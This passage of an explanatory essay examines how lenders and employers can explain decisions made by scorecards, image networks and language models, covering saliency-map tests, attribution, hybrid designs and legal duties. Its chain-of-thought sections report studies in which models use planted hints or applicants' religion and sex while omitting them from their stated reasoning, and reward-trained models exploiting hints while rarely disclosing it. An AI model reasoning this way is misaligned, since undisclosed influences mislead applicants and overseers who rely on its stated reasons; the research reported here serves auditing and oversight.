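A readable model still doesn't determine which reasons for a refusal are the principal ones. Anyone can read the three-term formula used to refuse the four-factor applicant, but the principal reasons still depend on how the lender divides the joint effect of history and utilisation. An EBM with terms for pairs of features has the same problem. The lender at least knows that there is a joint effect and can describe it in the letter instead of hiding it in an average.

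An additive model can also become too large to understand. One of the credit data sets in the 2026 comparison has 2,986 variables, and nobody could keep even hundreds of curves in mind. Billa and colleagues distinguish models that a person can work through as a whole, such as small trees, from models that a person can only inspect piece by piece, such as EBMs. The contributions in a large additive model remain exact, but the lender still has to choose a few for the letter.

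Correlated features make the reasons for a score ambiguous, even in a small model. Suppose almost every borrower has the same number of late payments over the past year as over the past two years. For someone with two late payments, one model adds 0.9 to the risk score for the one-year count and nothing for the two-year count, and another does the reverse. A third adds 2 for the one-year count and subtracts 1.1 for the two-year count. All three give nearly everyone the same score, but the third seems to reward late payments. A monotonic constraint would rule out the third model but wouldn't decide between the other two. Rudin welcomes this variety because experts can choose the model they find most sensible, but a lender could also choose the most convenient one.

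An interpretable model may have opaque inputs. A scorecard with five lines is easy to read, but if one line is a score bought from an agency, the applicant learns little from that line. Baesens and colleagues compressed data sets with more than 99 usable features into mathematical combinations of the original variables. A logistic regression on such combinations has readable weights, but its inputs mean nothing to an applicant.

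A readable model can also be wrong or unfair. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for building additive models from simple rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or data collection methods. A rule that penalises jobs shorter than 18 months doesn't show that anything changes after 18 months. A reviewer who can read the rule can question it, but an official who finds it plausible may be less inclined to.

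### Whether the law requires readable models

None of the European or American laws discussed here requires an interpretable model. Rudin complains that the GDPR requires only an explanation and leaves it unclear whether that explanation must be accurate or complete. The CJEU has since partly resolved this. The CFPB's withdrawn circular of May 2022 came closest to restricting models, and Regulation B still has much the same practical effect if a lender can't find accurate reasons for its model's refusals.

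Bordt and colleagues want interpretable models wherever the law demands a strong form of explanation. Rudin instead proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Equal performance can be hard to judge. On the GiveMeSomeCredit data, the EBM scored 0.002 below CatBoost, about as much as each model's results varied between test runs. A regulator could reasonably treat the two as equal, while a large lender might point to the money it would lose. Someone would also have to search for the interpretable model, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Rudin accepts that a rule applied too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems.

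Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Training the interpretable models would take little time. In TabArena, an EBM with default settings took a median of 4.7 seconds to train per 1,000 cases, compared with 6.8 seconds for CatBoost. But a lender that wanted to keep its opaque model could compare it with a weak interpretable one. On GiveMeSomeCredit, a lender that tested only a linear model would report a loss of 0.026, thirteen times the loss with an EBM. The rule would therefore have to specify which interpretable methods the lender must try and how thoroughly it must tune them.

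## Explaining decisions made with deep networks and language models

An authority that assesses storm damage from photographs, or an employer that screens CVs with a language model, may have no interpretable model to use instead. It must then explain an opaque model whose inputs are pixels or words. Most post-hoc explanation methods work best on tables of named features and work poorly on these inputs.

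### Why pixels and words make poor reasons

An input to a loan decision, such as "two late payments", can also be a reason for it, but a single pixel in a photograph cannot. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has 50,176 such inputs. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their meaning depends on the words around them. Deleting "not" from "I was not dismissed for misconduct" turns a harmless sentence into a damaging one. A program that measures each word's influence by deleting it may therefore rate "not" as a major factor in a decision to interview the candidate, although nobody would call the word a reason for the invitation.

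Computing exact Shapley values also requires a score for every set of inputs, and for a CV of 600 words the number of sets has 181 digits. Programs therefore sample a tiny fraction of the sets, or group pixels into patches and words into sentences. Grouping gives more recognisable units, but as with credit factors, somebody has to choose the boundaries, and that choice can change the ranking.

It is also unclear what should replace a missing input. A lender can replace an applicant's income with another person's, but a patch of a photograph has no obvious substitute. Covering it in grey or black produces a picture unlike any in the network's training data.

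### Heat maps and the scrambled network

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that an attribution method rates as important. The simplest kind shows the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where S is the network's score for an answer such as "roof damaged" and x is the image. A pixel gets a high value if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Guided Backpropagation computes a similar map but discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Grad-CAM works on a late layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns, and produces a coarser map. For years, researchers often chose between such methods by looking at the pictures, which tests only whether a map is plausible.

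Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a better test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing the network had learned was left. At each step they compared the new heat map with the original. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal. In another test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

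Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a combination of it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of the object, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original, so regions that had counted for an answer might now count against it. Some maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and involves no trained model. An official who sees a map that neatly outlines broken tiles may therefore be seeing only the edges of the tiles.

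Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of pure noise does very well on the test, since it never resembles the original. They also argued that a faithful map should change only partly when the lower layers keep their trained weights, because the randomized layers above cannot respond to anything the lower layers ignore, such as a patch of grass. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients.

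This defence covers only networks that are partly scrambled, but Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled every layer. A map that stays the same after that can't be showing what the network learned in training. The test is still useful for rejecting a method for a particular use, but passing it proves very little.

Tests that remove parts of the image also have problems. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a network to classify breast MRI scans and removed regions of the scans, hottest first. If a map is faithful, the network's confidence should fall quickly, which gives a low score. The table shows scores for three methods and a random order, with four ways of removing a region.

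| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Blocked inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

When black patches replace the removed regions, HiResCAM looks slightly worse than chance, and the other two methods look barely better than chance. When the network ignores the removed regions instead, all three are clearly better than chance. The black patches probably disrupt the network so much that the order of removal hardly matters. The study covers one task and a classifier that was right only 57% of the time, but it shows how an authority could make a heat map look worthless or informative by choosing how to test it.

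An explanation method that works on one network may also fail on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods on eight image networks and 1,000 photographs. The average correlation between the networks' rankings of the methods was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On three networks, the hottest point of Grad-CAM's heatmap always fell inside a box drawn around the object, but about 60% of random points would too. Measured against the object's exact outline, no method placed more than 60% of its heat on the object on any network. Heat elsewhere isn't necessarily a mistake, because the network may rely on the background. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) suggests that larger networks won't solve the problem.

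Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where the network found something. A red patch on the roof could mean either "tiles are missing" or "the roof is intact". A claimant who wants to dispute the finding needs it stated in words, which a concept bottleneck model can provide.

### Attribution over the words of an application

A language model is a deep network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An employer screening candidates might give the model the job description and a CV and ask whether to offer an interview. Attribution methods can divide the probability of "yes" among the words in the input.

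This works best when the text is a form with few fields, because there are few combinations to score. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) computed SHAP values for language models that classified financial records written out as text. The SHAP values differed from the models' generated explanations of which features mattered, so a lender that relied on those explanations could send an applicant different reasons from a lender that used SHAP values.

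Decisions based on free text are harder to explain, because influence can be spread over many small clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral CVs without names, changing details such as languages, hobbies and voluntary work to hint at the candidate's sex and at one of four ethnic groups in Singapore. The 18 language models tested could often infer both, and systematically favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. A list of the most influential words might accurately include a language, a hobby and a charity, but not show that all three hint at the candidate's ethnicity or sex, which a rejected candidate would need to know for a discrimination claim.

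Attribution is also harder for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the input. If a model writes that a candidate lacks experience and then answers "no", an attribution method may assign most of the influence to that sentence rather than to the CV. To trace the answer back to the CV, the employer has to change the CV and have the model reason again from the start, repeating this several times because the reasoning varies between runs.

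### The model's own stated reasoning

The easiest explanation to obtain is the one a language model writes itself. The steps it writes before an answer, called its chain of thought, read like the reasons a recruiter might give. But developers usually train a model to reach good answers, and it can do that without writing a complete account of what led to them.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models' explanations of their own answers by introducing a bias into the prompt. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in one version the correct answer to every example was option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, but gave other reasons for the choice. Only one of 426 explanations of biased answers mentioned the bias.

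Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied a similar design to models trained to reason at length. They added six types of hint to exam questions, such as a remark that the user favours one answer, and examined cases where the hint changed the model's choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but disclosed it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hint but used it anyway.

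Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models with openly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The results also depend on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Even so, the best of these models failed to acknowledge the hint in only about one case in ten, far less often than the models of 2023.

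Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An employer that deletes the reasoning and forwards only the answer would therefore often remove the most useful part of the explanation.

Hints in exam questions are a rather artificial test. In a hiring or benefits system, much of the information comes from files that the software retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models on this point. They gave each model a clue to the user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether its answer followed the clue and whether its reasoning recorded a decision to do so. They calculated

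share of silent influence = share of answers that follow the clue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the clue and the reasoning discloses this in 40% of them, the influence is undisclosed in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all cases. For every model, disclosure was less common when the same text appeared in a retrieved document instead of the user's message. It was also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Telling the model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. The test doesn't establish that the clue caused each answer, but the results should concern any employer whose software reads CVs from a database.

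The most direct evidence comes from a study of decisions the law covers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job candidates, loans and university applications. They used a program to generate attributes that might matter, write two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and compare the decisions. They counted an attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

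Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, with the debt-to-income ratio as the stated reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and religion appeared in its reasoning in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women for loans without this appearing in their reasoning. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone.

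These effects are small, and for most applicants the sentence about religion probably made no difference. But where it did, a refusal letter based on the stated reasoning would cite the debt ratio and omit the fact that changed the decision. That letter would be inaccurate under Regulation B and would conceal a ground that American lending law forbids. The experiment is limited because a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended attribute, and because the models date from 2025. However, the program found 85% of the biases that the researchers planted as a check.

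There is also evidence that a model's stated reasons contain information about how it decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help another model predict the first model's behaviour on related inputs. They helped for every model tested, but even for the best ones they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints, though less of it in models trained to reason.

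A bank will struggle to compare the strongest commercial models on this point. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review published in November, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such results in its safety reports.

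A language model's stated reasons are best treated as hypotheses to test. If the stated reason for rejecting an applicant is a gap in employment, the employer can remove the gap from the CV and run the model again several times to see whether the decision changes. This can confirm a stated reason, but it won't reveal an unstated one unless somebody thinks of testing it.

### Tracing the internal computation

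Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by looking inside the network. In circuit tracing, they train a substitute for parts of the model, made of units that respond to recognisable ideas. They then draw a graph of how these units influence one another to produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

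A legal explanation has to avoid this kind of mismatch, and internal tracing comes closer than any other method to describing a procedure "actually applied". But the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs describe the substitute model, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and they leave out how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. Explaining a hiring decision would also mean tracing a CV and a job description, which are much longer than a sum.

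A narrower use is more promising for auditors, who can look for one internal representation without explaining everything else the model does. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that internal representations of race and sex drive biases in hiring decisions. Those biases are similar to the ones Arcuschin and colleagues' own program detected. Finding one representation is not enough for a rejected candidate, who needs an account of everything that mattered in their case.

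Many employers couldn't use these methods anyway, because they rent a model over the internet and have no access to its internals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers explanation methods alongside legal duties, including an Indian rule requiring lenders to give rejected loan applicants the main reasons in writing. It rates this kind of interpretability as "Immature; not yet a compliance instrument".

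### The argument that language models cannot comply

In *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that the law and the technology are incompatible. They compare explanation methods with six regulatory frameworks, from the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bank for International Settlements. They argue that each method fails on language models because exact SHAP values take too long to compute over tokens, LIME's rankings change when the calculation is repeated, and a model's stated reasoning leaves out real influences on its output. They describe current practice as "regulatory compliance theater" and want either fundamental advances or limits on where financial firms may use these models.

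Their strongest argument is the one against stated reasoning, although it relies on older numbers. The 1 in 426 figure is from 2023, and Young's results show how much the rate has risen in some models. The figure of under 2% comes from models that learned to exploit hints for a reward, which is very different from an ordinary loan decision. But Regulation B requires accurate reasons in every notice, and a method that omits an influence in one case out of ten doesn't meet that standard without further checks.

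The computational argument is weaker. No regulator requires exact Shapley values over tokens. A lender can treat each field of an application as one unit, and with 12 fields it needs 4,096 runs of the model for each applicant. That takes a lot of computation but is possible, and sampling would reduce the number of runs. LIME's instability is also partly due to sample size. Free text remains difficult because it has no natural fields and nobody knows in advance which clues to group together.

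Guo and colleagues also point out that 72% of British financial firms use AI and that Americans owe over 5 trillion dollars in consumer credit. The first figure covers AI of every kind and the second covers the whole credit market, so neither is much help in estimating how many people have been refused credit by a language model.

One of the six counterarguments the paper examines is that regulators could judge outcomes instead of explanations. A supervisor could run paired applications like those of Arcuschin and colleagues and penalise a lender whose model responds to religion. This would probably catch more discrimination than reading refusal letters. However, it would not tell an applicant why she was refused, which both Regulation B and the GDPR entitle her to know. Outcome tests can therefore supplement the present duties, but could replace them only if legislators changed the law.

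### Letting a language model read and a readable model decide

Hybrid designs are a better answer to Guo and colleagues. A language model reads the documents and fills in a form, and an interpretable model decides from the form alone. An employer might use the language model to extract years of relevant experience, licences held and languages spoken, then apply a scorecard to these facts. The scorecard explains the decision exactly. If the form credits a candidate with two years of experience and her CV shows four, she can point to the error and the employer can recalculate her score. The hybrid replaces an unexplained judgement with a decision based on recorded facts, which is the easiest kind to challenge.

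In a related design, the language model translates a question into a short program, which ordinary software then runs. Young describes this approach, by Lyu and colleagues, as faithful by construction, because the program produces the answer. It should suit decisions on benefits with fixed rules on income and household size. Young notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into a program. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, reviews such combinations of neural networks and explicit rules as an alternative to explaining financial models afterwards.

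The guarantee covers only the second half of the process. If the form has a line for "communication skills, 1 to 5", the language model is making a judgement again, and a preference for formal writing could influence the rating without anyone noticing. The employer can limit this by restricting the form to facts that a person could verify in the document, and by storing the passage that supports each one. It can also run paired CVs through the extraction step to see whether a hobby or a name changes how the form is filled in.

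Under this restriction, a fact that isn't on the form can't help the candidate, however relevant it is, and some jobs depend on qualities that no list of verifiable facts captures. For those jobs, the employer has to give up either relevant information or the ability to explain its decision. The choice is easier in consumer credit, since most of the data already come as named features. Guo and colleagues are therefore right to doubt a language model that decides alone from free text, but their title is too broad if it includes systems in which the language model only reads the text.

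### Letters written by language models

A language model can also write the letter when another model has made the decision. It receives a list of attributions, such as SHAP values from a tree ensemble, and turns them into sentences. Its own reasoning is irrelevant to the decision, and the text can be checked against the list. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system of this type for bank staff who investigate accounts used to move stolen money. These staff may have to process hundreds of alerts a day, and charts of SHAP values slow them down.

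*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes between asking a language model to put feature attributions into words and asking it to work out a credit model's important features by itself. For the first use, it measures whether the text preserves the order of the features supplied. It concludes that formal attribution methods should remain the primary source of the explanation. This is sound advice because a language model with only general knowledge of lending can easily give the reasons a typical bank would have, regardless of what this bank's model did. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that this can happen even when the language model receives the correct values.

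A fluent letter to the four-factor applicant, whose largest attributions are for delinquency and inquiries, could still put the factors in the wrong order or present a strength as a weakness. Software can catch both errors by comparing the text with the list. It is harder to catch an addition that sounds helpful, such as "With fewer recent inquiries, you would have qualified." This seems to follow from the list, but without the inquiries her score would still have been 7, above the threshold of 6. The attributions don't contain the information needed for that sentence, so the language model would have generated the claim without evidence.

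A letter can also add a justification, for example that frequent inquiries suggest financial stress. The bank may never have checked whether this is true of its customers, but the applicant will read it as the bank's position and may argue against it in vain.

Errors from the attribution method and the language model accumulate. If the attribution method identifies the right reasons for 90% of applicants, the language model reports them correctly in 95% of letters, and the two kinds of error are independent, about 86% of letters are right. A bank that refuses 100,000 applicants a year would then send roughly 14,500 wrong letters. Checking the letters against the attributions can remove only the errors that the language model introduced.

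The bank hardly needs a language model to write an American adverse action notice, since a few fixed phrases are enough and a simple program can select them. A language model is more useful for a European explanation, which has to include more. The bank can restrict the model to rewording statements that other software has already computed, including any counterfactual, and reject any draft that contains a number or reason not found in those statements.
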